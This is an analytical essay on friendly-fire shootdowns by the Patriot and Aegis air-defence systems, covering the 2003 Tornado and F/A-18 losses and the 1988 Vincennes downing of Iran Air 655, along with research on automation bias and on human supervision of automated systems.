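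How much time the crew had affects how much a more cautious crew could have done. The RAF board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because the jet's flight path was changing. The crew could have waited if it had a minute, but with ten seconds it would have had to hold fire against what looked like an incoming missile and hope that the label changed very soon. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

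### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

One or two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot near Najaf attacked a Patriot battery. A radar had locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired an anti-radiation missile. The missile wrecked the Patriot's radar but hurt no one, according to Trench Art's account, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war. The reporter Riggs was with the battery, and an account in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs as saying that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars had hit them.

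Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuvering hard and calling airborne controllers to break the lock. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot had not known whose radar it was. Some other pilots were openly glad to have one fewer Patriot radar pointed at them.

### Standby, ready and the loss of the F/A-18

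After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted each target checked a second time before a launch. They had crews put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing but lets the computer continue to track and rank targets. They left the batteries in automatic mode, presumably to keep the speed of automatic fire available, although semi-automatic mode exists for this kind of check.

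| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing launches | A missile launches if an operator presses the engage button |
| Automatic mode | Nothing launches | A missile launches at a target the computer has selected, unless someone stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, a person still has to decide whether to fire after the launchers are made ready, but in automatic mode, making them ready in effect fires them if the computer already has a target. An officer who thinks of standby as the safeguard and forgets about the mode can set off a launch with an order that sounds preparatory.

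On 2 April, just after midnight according to Riggs, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Patriot crews were on high alert because intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's coordination center, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was protecting.

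Riggs, relying on unnamed Army sources, identifies the battery under apparent attack as Echo Battery, which the television crew had recently left. Its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position. The symbol looked more credible than any false track the soldiers had seen, and it indicated that several batteries were tracking the same missile.

According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports made everyone involved increasingly confident. But the reports were not independent, because the batteries had the same type of radar and the center's track came at least partly from their reports. If interference between the radars had produced the track, it might have caused several batteries to see a missile that wasn't there.

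The tactical director at the coordination center then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that two PAC-3 interceptors killed White.

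According to Central Command's summary, however, the center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account of the order is more likely to be right. Riggs had described the same order, and the automatic launch that followed, 13 years before Hawley did, and a short official summary could easily have reported the order's effect, the launch, as the order itself. If Hawley's account is right, nobody deliberately decided to fire at that moment.

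Echo Battery's crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile, but according to Riggs's sources, the interceptors launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the display at Alpha Battery reclassified the second F/A-18, flown by White's wingman, from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha Battery was farther from the front and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch.

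### Was it a real track or a false one?

According to Central Command's summary, the batteries tracked White's F/A-18 and mistook it for a missile, but the summary does not explain how. Hawley's 2007 review also states that Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars*, published ten years later, Hawley instead attributes the shootdown to a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In this account, the battery fired at a missile that did not exist, and when the interceptor neared the expected position and turned on its own seeker, it found no missile and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

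False tracks were common. Riggs reported hundreds of them before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). Soldiers had only malfunctioning cell phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. Once, before the war, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center of Riggs's battalion shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

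A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. An internal Army review concluded that sharing the battery's experience could have reduced the problem, but Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received the information. Raytheon's trainer with Riggs's battalion could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, so the soldiers had to work out for themselves how to tell a false track from a real missile.

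Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed a way in which the radars could have created such tracks. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its own pulse takes to return. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two similar radars tracking the same aircraft. If one radar receives an echo of the other's pulse and treats it as its own, it times the echo from the wrong moment and places an object at the wrong distance. The error is:

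range error = (c × Δt + ΔR) ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light. Δt is how much earlier the receiving radar sent its pulse than the other radar did, and ΔR is how much farther the aircraft is from the other radar than from the receiving one. The sum is halved because a radar calculates range as if the pulse had traveled out from it and back.

Suppose the aircraft is equally far from both radars and the pulses are 100 microseconds apart. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so the false object appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. If the gap then shrinks by about seven microseconds every second, the false object approaches the radar roughly one kilometer per second faster than the aircraft does. That is about three times the speed of sound, a speed a ballistic missile can reach. These timings are invented, but they show that an error of a few microseconds per second could make an ordinary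 jet produce a false object with a missile's speed.

Some sources support interference as a cause. *Machine Failing* accepts it for the F/A-18, though not for the Tornado. The Arms Control Association describes an Army report that concluded that electronic signals had interfered with one another and might have contributed to the shootdown of a US fighter. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Postol said in the same article that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach friendly jets, which suggests that they were first heading toward something else.

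Postol's idea might reconcile the two accounts of the F/A-18. The false track would have consisted of real echoes from White's jet, displaced in distance, so the batteries would have mistaken the jet for a missile even though nothing was flying where they aimed. The false object would also have been in roughly the same direction from the radar as the jet, which could help explain how the interceptor found the jet. The idea fits Alpha Battery's case less well, because its display reportedly changed an existing aircraft symbol into a missile symbol, which seems more like a classification error on a real track.

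The available evidence does not settle the matter. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and CNAS reports that Army investigators still could not explain why the interceptor hit the jet. The accounts do agree that the batteries reported a ballistic missile that did not exist and that the launch followed an order from the coordination center.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the computer misclassified a real track, better classification criteria or a valid IFF reply might have prevented the launch. If the track was false, better IFF might not have helped, because there was no aircraft there to reply. Engineers would instead have to stop the radars from confusing one another's signals, and perhaps limit how far an interceptor can stray from its target. In both cases, the error with the launchers was readying them while the batteries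 were in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have prepared them to fire but left the decision to a person.

### Patriot loses its authority to fire

After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art, and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which they considered more reliable. Hawley writes that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, also withdrew the batteries' authority to fire at anything, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

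This rule would have prevented the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado from firing on its own authority. It also made missile defense largely impractical, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched no more interceptors in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came, though commanders could not have counted on that when they imposed the restriction.

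The new rule may not have reached every unit at once. Riggs's sources say that on the day after the shootdown, Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles simultaneously. The battery had lost contact with the coordination center and still had authority to fire when out of contact, but its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The restrictions on Patriot lasted well beyond the war, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still had the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

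An Army board of inquiry also recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general. The board decided that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and faulted the director for failing to do so. Hawley considered this unfair and obvious hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley doubted that they knew they had fired on an F/A-18. To stop the engagement, the director would have had to realize during the interceptors' short flight that the batteries had fired automatically and that the target was not a missile.

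A rewritten copy of an NBC News story, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details. The reprimand was apparently never issued. When Central Command released its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

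## Reading the display under pressure: USS Vincennes in 1988

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on wrong information from their computers. In 1988, the computers aboard the USS Vincennes correctly tracked the altitude, speed and course of Iran Air Flight 655 until the ship's missiles hit it, but the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense released its report with comments by General Crist and Admiral Crowe. Engineers used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second and most of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not show what the captain and two senior officers had displayed on their own consoles. According to Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex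 Dynamic Systems*, nobody recorded the crew's internal voice circuit either. The aircraft's movements are therefore well established, but accounts of what the crew said about them rely largely on memory.

### A gun battle and a warning of attack

The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had struck the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and US commanders had since told their captains that they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, the US had assessed that Iran might have fitted it with anti-ship missiles, but had no intelligence that Iran had done so.

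Experience in the Gulf suggested the same thing. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights crossed the region in one week that July. Crews rarely challenged airliners because most flew high and came from neutral countries, which made them easy to recognize. An airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas was harder to recognize because it was still low and coming from Iran.

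At 9:45 a.m. on 3 July (all times are Iranian local time), the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in, and at 10:13 both opened fire on the boats. The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, thought the boats were the most urgent threat and kept his large display on them.

### From takeoff to launch

Flight 655 took off at 10:17, and the Vincennes's radar detected it almost at once. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor looked for it in the airline schedule but found no match. The flight was 27 minutes late. The investigation's list of that Sunday's departures shows it scheduled for 9:50 and the next airliner for 12:40, so anyone who allowed for a delay would have found only one possible match. Cox also blames the dim light in the combat information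 center and confusion over time zones.

At about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a Mode 2 IFF reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor was using a separate IFF panel that received replies from one area at a time. Selecting the airliner had set the panel to an area near Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with the aircraft, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds. In that day's weather, radio signals could travel unusually far along the sea surface. The reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, which the airliner had by then left well behind.

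The main computer, which attached each IFF reply to a particular track, recorded only a Mode 3 code, 6760, for Flight 655, and never Mode 2. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command team, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode 3, but still believed it was an F-14. Fogarty also suggested that the operators might have confused the code with a Mode 1 reply from another aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. That aircraft took off around the time of the missile launch, so its reply could have muddled memories afterward but could not have caused the announcement at 10:20.

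In the same minute, a shell jammed in the ship's forward gun. The crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Another operator typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen. The captain's air-warfare adviser, seated beside him, reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander. The adviser was also handling radio reports on both the air and the surface battle, which left him less time to check the track himself.

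About a minute later, an officer noticed the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. He had told the task force commander that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held fire at that range because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The crew aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft instead. A fighter pilot would probably have received a warning and might have turned away, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such a radar.

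The voice reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until 10:23:45, when it was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending. By Crowe's account, the captain gave the order to fire at 10:24:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

| Time | What crew members reported or later recalled | What the ship's computers recorded |
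|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | 47 miles away, Mode 3 code 6760 |
| 10:20 | Mode 2 code 1100, an F-14 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode 3 only |
| 10:22 | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending | 8,400 feet at 25 miles; 10,000 feet and 360 knots at 20 miles |
| 10:23 | About 7,800 feet at 15 miles, 450 knots | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, 371 to 382 knots during that minute |
| 10:24 | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending | 12,370 feet at 12 miles; 12,950 feet and 385 knots at 10 miles |

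The crew also told the captain that the aircraft had left its route and was moving into an attack position, but its recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees. The aircraft was about three miles from the center of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, but the large screen showed the corridor only as a single line.

### Ten warnings

The Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tried to reach the aircraft by radio. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency, three on the civilian one, and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* cites a finding by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that the warnings went out on the wrong frequency to an "Iranian F-14" that did not exist. This is a fair description of some of the military-frequency calls,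 but the Vincennes's civilian-frequency calls addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course, speed and approximate position.

Fogarty considered even such descriptions ambiguous and recommended that warnings include the aircraft's Mode 3 code, which its pilot would know. He thought the Iran Air pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Crowe called the failure to monitor it significantly negligent. Responding to a warning by mistake could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight had obeyed a US warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

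The warnings also show that people in the same room as the captain were correctly reading out the aircraft's rising altitude less than two minutes before he fired. In recordings of the civilian frequency supplied by a British warship, HMS Beaver, the calls gave the aircraft's height as 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 10,000 feet at 10:22, in line with the Vincennes's computers.

### Why the crew thought it was descending

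Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so it asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. The two specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The tactical information coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. He worried that the gun battle was distracting the officers, so he repeated his warnings at every break on the voice circuit and was shouting by the end. He also thought the junior officer coordinating air defense was weak and had in effect taken over that officer's role.

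This explains why the mistake was consistent with an attack, and why the coordinator did not change his mind when his second IFF query failed to confirm Mode 2. It does less to explain why three other people supported his report of a descent. They may have heard it from him, since Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached the conclusion independently. This also doesn't explain how the coordinator came to report a descent while looking at a display that showed the altitude increasing.

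Fogarty's explanation was that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers on his own console. The details of his testimony fit this well. Crist wrote that the coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that results from reading miles of range as thousands of feet. The coordinator recalled a steady altitude until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The airliner had been at 11,000 feet a few miles earlier, so a range of 11 miles misread as 11,000 feet would have sounded normal. None of this proves that he mixed up the numbers, and it would not explain why some people remembered a descent beginning at 20 miles or more.

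Some of those memories may come from after the missiles hit. Several people recalled that the airliner was at 7,800 feet before or at the launch, and one said he had not been able to get the number out of his mind. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile struck it. Fogarty used this to explain one supervisor's memory, but it could easily explain why the others gave the same figure.

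### The track that changed its number

Captain Rogers had another explanation, which Dotterway examined in her thesis. Ships that share tracks over a data link use one four-digit number for each aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The Sides had also detected it and entered it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting the operators to the change.

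That released 4474 for reuse. By coincidence, the destroyer USS Spruance gave the number to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, and HMS Manchester brought the track into the Vincennes's network. In Rogers's account, when the airliner was about 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the number and answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which was correct for the A-6.

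The tapes support part of this. At 10:22 an operator at a fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. Its data showed an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never went faster than 385 knots, yet two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450. Another remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet when the airliner was at 8,400. These numbers are close to the A-6's and are hard to explain by stress alone.

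Dotterway went further and argued from statistics that the crew had been tracking two aircraft. She took the recollections that differed most from the tapes, nine data points from eight people, and found that they formed a descending line, with a correlation between time and height of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because she had already removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes, and the line depends heavily on one person's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22. Without that point, the correlation weakens to about −0.46. The other eight points lie between 5,500 and 7,800 feet, and several match heights that the airliner passed through as it fell. The eight people do not include the tactical information coordinator, whose reports did the most to spread the idea of a descent.

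Timing is a further problem. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, so by about 10:23:45 at the latest. The coordinator's reports of a descent began around then and continued until the launch. A look at the A-6's altitude might have suggested a descent, but nobody could have read it from the screen in the last 20 seconds. Whoever selected the track would also have had to overlook its range of 110 miles, when the aircraft in question was about 20 miles away.

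Fogarty denied that a track-number crossover had occurred, but he found only that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which does not address the reuse of 4474. Rogers had an obvious interest in the theory, and Dotterway's sequence of track numbers relies on interviews with Rogers. Cox presents the mix-up as established fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls it "one possible explanation", which seems right. The mix-up probably explains some early confusion better than it explains the final reports.

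### A number without a trend

The display design made any of these errors harder to catch. The four large screens in front of the command team showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To find it, an officer had to select the track and read a number on a small display at the console. That display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the officer had to remember the previous number and compare it with the new one.

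An officer busy with gunboats could therefore easily fail to check. Crowe visited a mock-up of the system with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and separating crucial data from the rest. The Navy later changed its displays.

The lack of an altitude trend on the display does not explain why the aircraft was falsely reported as descending. The talkers who broadcast the warnings read the height correctly from the same system, and the officer who called out a possible airliner had noticed that it was rising. The adviser had the height on the console directly in front of him but did not look at it. The display better explains why the false report went uncorrected than how it began. The report may have begun with the swap of range and height, or with the A-6.

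### Whether the right height would have saved the airliner

The three senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Crowe doubted that any single error was decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that without the F-14 report the track would have remained "assumed hostile" because it was closing on the ship from a military airfield and not answering.

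Crowe was right that a climb did not rule out an attack, but it was still strong evidence against one. Fogarty called height one of the most useful signs of harmless intent. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass his 20-mile limit because a sign of attack was missing. This suggests that he was still weighing the evidence and that a correct report of the climb could have led him to wait longer. How much longer is unclear, because he did not want to let a possible attacker come much closer than ten miles.

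Two crew members on the Sides recognized the aircraft as a regular airline flight and said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember being told. The ship's captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's poor ability to attack ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports his view that it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson kept his judgment to himself because he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had a better picture. The Sides was not in the gun battle, though, and the airliner was not heading straight for it, so its crew had an easier judgment to make than the Vincennes crew did.

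### The inquiry and its critics

The first official account repeated the ship's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was outside its air corridor, diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles an hour, and giving electronic signs of an F-14. The speed and height match the ship's report after the shootdown, which gave 445 knots (512 miles an hour) and 7,800 feet. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, John Buche, then a State Department official, recalls that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

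Fogarty's inquiry corrected those claims but had limits. Fogarty served on the staff of US Central Command, whose ships he was investigating. The medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed. Iran held the wreckage and the passenger list, and Fogarty had to ask for them through diplomatic channels. He recommended no punishment. Crist still sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but Crowe advised against it and Carlucci had it withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

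The most serious omission concerned the ship's position. The Vincennes's warnings to the aircraft said the ship was in international waters, and Crowe told the press the same. But according to Cox, the ship had chased the gunboats into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders, and the Navy cut this from the first public version of the report. Crowe later admitted the error. The admiral who gave permission to fire on the boats did not know where the ship was. Cox adds that the boats were not attacking merchant ships at the time and that their shots near the helicopter were probably a warning.

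The ship's position matters a good deal for responsibility, though it has little bearing on how the crew misread a radar track. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for starting the gun battle and then letting an airliner fly into it. That argument is much weaker if the Vincennes had pursued the boats into Iranian waters. Some other naval officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the danger he then had to defend his ship against. Cox also describes film shot aboard the ship that shows cheering and confusion among the crew.

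Iran believes that the United States shot down the airliner deliberately and regards it as a war crime, but the crew's behavior fits a mistake better. The Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14 at 10:49, and the task force passed this up the chain of command before it noted that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. These messages are unlikely to have been a cover story, because the ship's own tapes contradicted them and the Navy sent the tapes for analysis within two days. The captain could still have been reckless, and Fogarty's finding that he acted prudently did little to persuade his critics.

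### Automation bias, algorithm aversion or neither

Later writers have used the shootdown to illustrate two opposite faults. Brookings' *In the Loop?* describes it as a case of people trusting a computer too much. In its account, Aegis showed an F-14 icon, and nobody on the command crew challenged it despite contrary data. The Stanley Center likewise writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it. If so, the fault was automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on a machine's output.

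Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), by contrast, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of how West Point cadets respond to advice from algorithms, presents this as algorithm aversion, the unwarranted rejection of a machine's correct output.

Aegis did not make the identification that both accounts attribute to it. It was not designed to recognize types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator applied the label "assumed enemy", the identification supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator typed that on the screen. Fogarty's findings do not show that the computer identified an airliner either. The computer correctly reported a climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 code, which was consistent with an airliner.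 But Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3 and sometimes followed civilian routes, so a person still had to interpret the data.

The officers who mattered most described trusting people. The adviser testified that he had relied on operators he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them, and Rogers said that his confidence in the adviser had confirmed the threat for him. Automation bias may still have played a smaller part. Once "F-14" was on the large screen, a person's guess looked much like the radar data around it, and some of the crew may have trusted it more for that reason. The identification supervisor also read too much into a single reply on the IFF panel.

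Algorithm aversion fits slightly better in one respect, since the crew would have done better to rely on the computer's data. But the West Point study defines it as rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favor of one's own judgment. Aegis made no recommendation about what the aircraft was, and the adviser could hardly have rejected a number he never looked at. If the track-number theory is right, somebody read and believed an accurate readout for the wrong aircraft.

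The distinction affects what a navy should teach its crews. Teaching this crew to be more skeptical of the computer would have made things worse, and teaching them to accept its identifications would have been useless because it had not identified the aircraft. The adviser needed to read the altitude on his console twice, a few seconds apart, and notice that it had increased.

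## Supervising a machine that is usually right

The Vincennes crew had to work out for themselves what kind of aircraft was approaching. In a Patriot battery, the computer usually classifies and ranks the tracks, mostly correctly, while the operators watch for the occasional mistake. People are bad at this kind of supervision, and there is some evidence that they get worse at it as the machine makes fewer mistakes.

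One problem is that operators get bored. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes have operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can write entries without thinking about what they mean. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," according to Hawley.

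Designers also often automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, and those remaining tasks may not make a coherent job. Someone who only monitors a system gets less practice at running it and understands it less well. The operator still has to take over in the most unusual situations, which they are least prepared to handle.

Checking the machine also rarely turns up an error. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every recommendation finds one error per hundred checks, and skipping the checks usually has no consequences. Hawley and colleagues cite experimental results in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed.

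### Telling one failure from another

An operator who lets a wrongful shot go ahead may have trusted the machine too much, missed the warning signs, or misunderstood what the system was doing. Investigators would need different evidence for each explanation. In other cases, the machine is right and the operator overrules it.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
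| Lapse of vigilance | The operator stops watching closely and misses something on the display | Console records show no response while the warning was on screen, and such misses become more common late in a shift |
| Loss of situational awareness | The operator is paying attention but has a wrong picture of the airspace or of the system's state | Questioned immediately, the operator gives the wrong operating mode or the wrong positions for nearby aircraft |
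| Automation bias | The operator accepts a wrong output without a proper check, or despite contrary evidence | Fresh crews who see the same data without the machine's label hold their fire |
| Algorithm aversion | The operator sees a correct output and rejects it | Fresh crews accept the same advice when they think it comes from a person |

For the last two tests, investigators must replay the recorded data to other crews and change one thing. To find automation bias, they also need evidence that the operator's trust in the machine was unwarranted given what the operator knew. More than one failure can occur in the same accident, since an operator who trusts the machine may stop watching it.

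Neither shootdown in 2003 looks much like a lapse of vigilance, although Vane initially suspected a "lack of vigilance" and the Army Research Laboratory named its inquiry Patriot Vigilance. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track and queried it, and the crews involved in the loss of the F/A-18 were on high alert. If the tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not realize that the batteries were in automatic mode, that was a loss of situational awareness. The Tornado shootdown is a better candidate for automation bias, but the crew had little evidence against the computer's label. Whether it was automation bias depends on how a fresh crew would have judged the same descending track without the missile symbol.

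### Students and pilots in simulators

Psychologists have used similar comparisons to show that automation bias exists. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

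The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six false instructions. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. One student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

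Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. An organization that looked only at the average would have good reason to adopt the aid, but doing so would introduce a kind of error that had hardly existed before.

On average, the students guessed the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not make these errors out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks tended to follow more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66). That is only a correlation among about 40 people, and some students may have settled on this explanation after making the errors.

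A second experiment, with 144 students, tested whether a partner would help. The question matters for Patriot, which has two operators at its consoles. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error, though the second student also had a set of multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

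Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. This was perhaps less unreasonable than it sounds, because the displays resembled those of a four-engine Boeing 747-400, and ignoring a real fire could be much worse than losing one engine for no reason. The same reasoning applies to a Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for it, except that firing as a precaution may kill someone.

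Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce such errors. It had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The study also found that pilots sometimes "remembered" expected warning signs that had never appeared. Investigators should therefore be wary of testimony about what an operator saw, as the Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes also found.

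### Nine countries and West Point

Two later studies used a task closer to air defense. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished testing and training.

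About 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge producing too much confidence. People followed advice slightly more often when it was said to come from a fully trained human than from a fully tested algorithm, but they preferred an algorithm still being tested to a human still in training.

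These percentages measure reliance, though, and some of that reliance was probably sensible. They count both people who switched from right to wrong and people who switched from wrong to right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

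Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, 8.3% of cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% of the public sample (15.0–21.3%) switched to the wrong answer when the algorithm gave wrong advice. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was fully tested as when it was not, a distinction that the public sample barely made.

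Military education could explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the study cannot establish that. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment removes only part of this advantage, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

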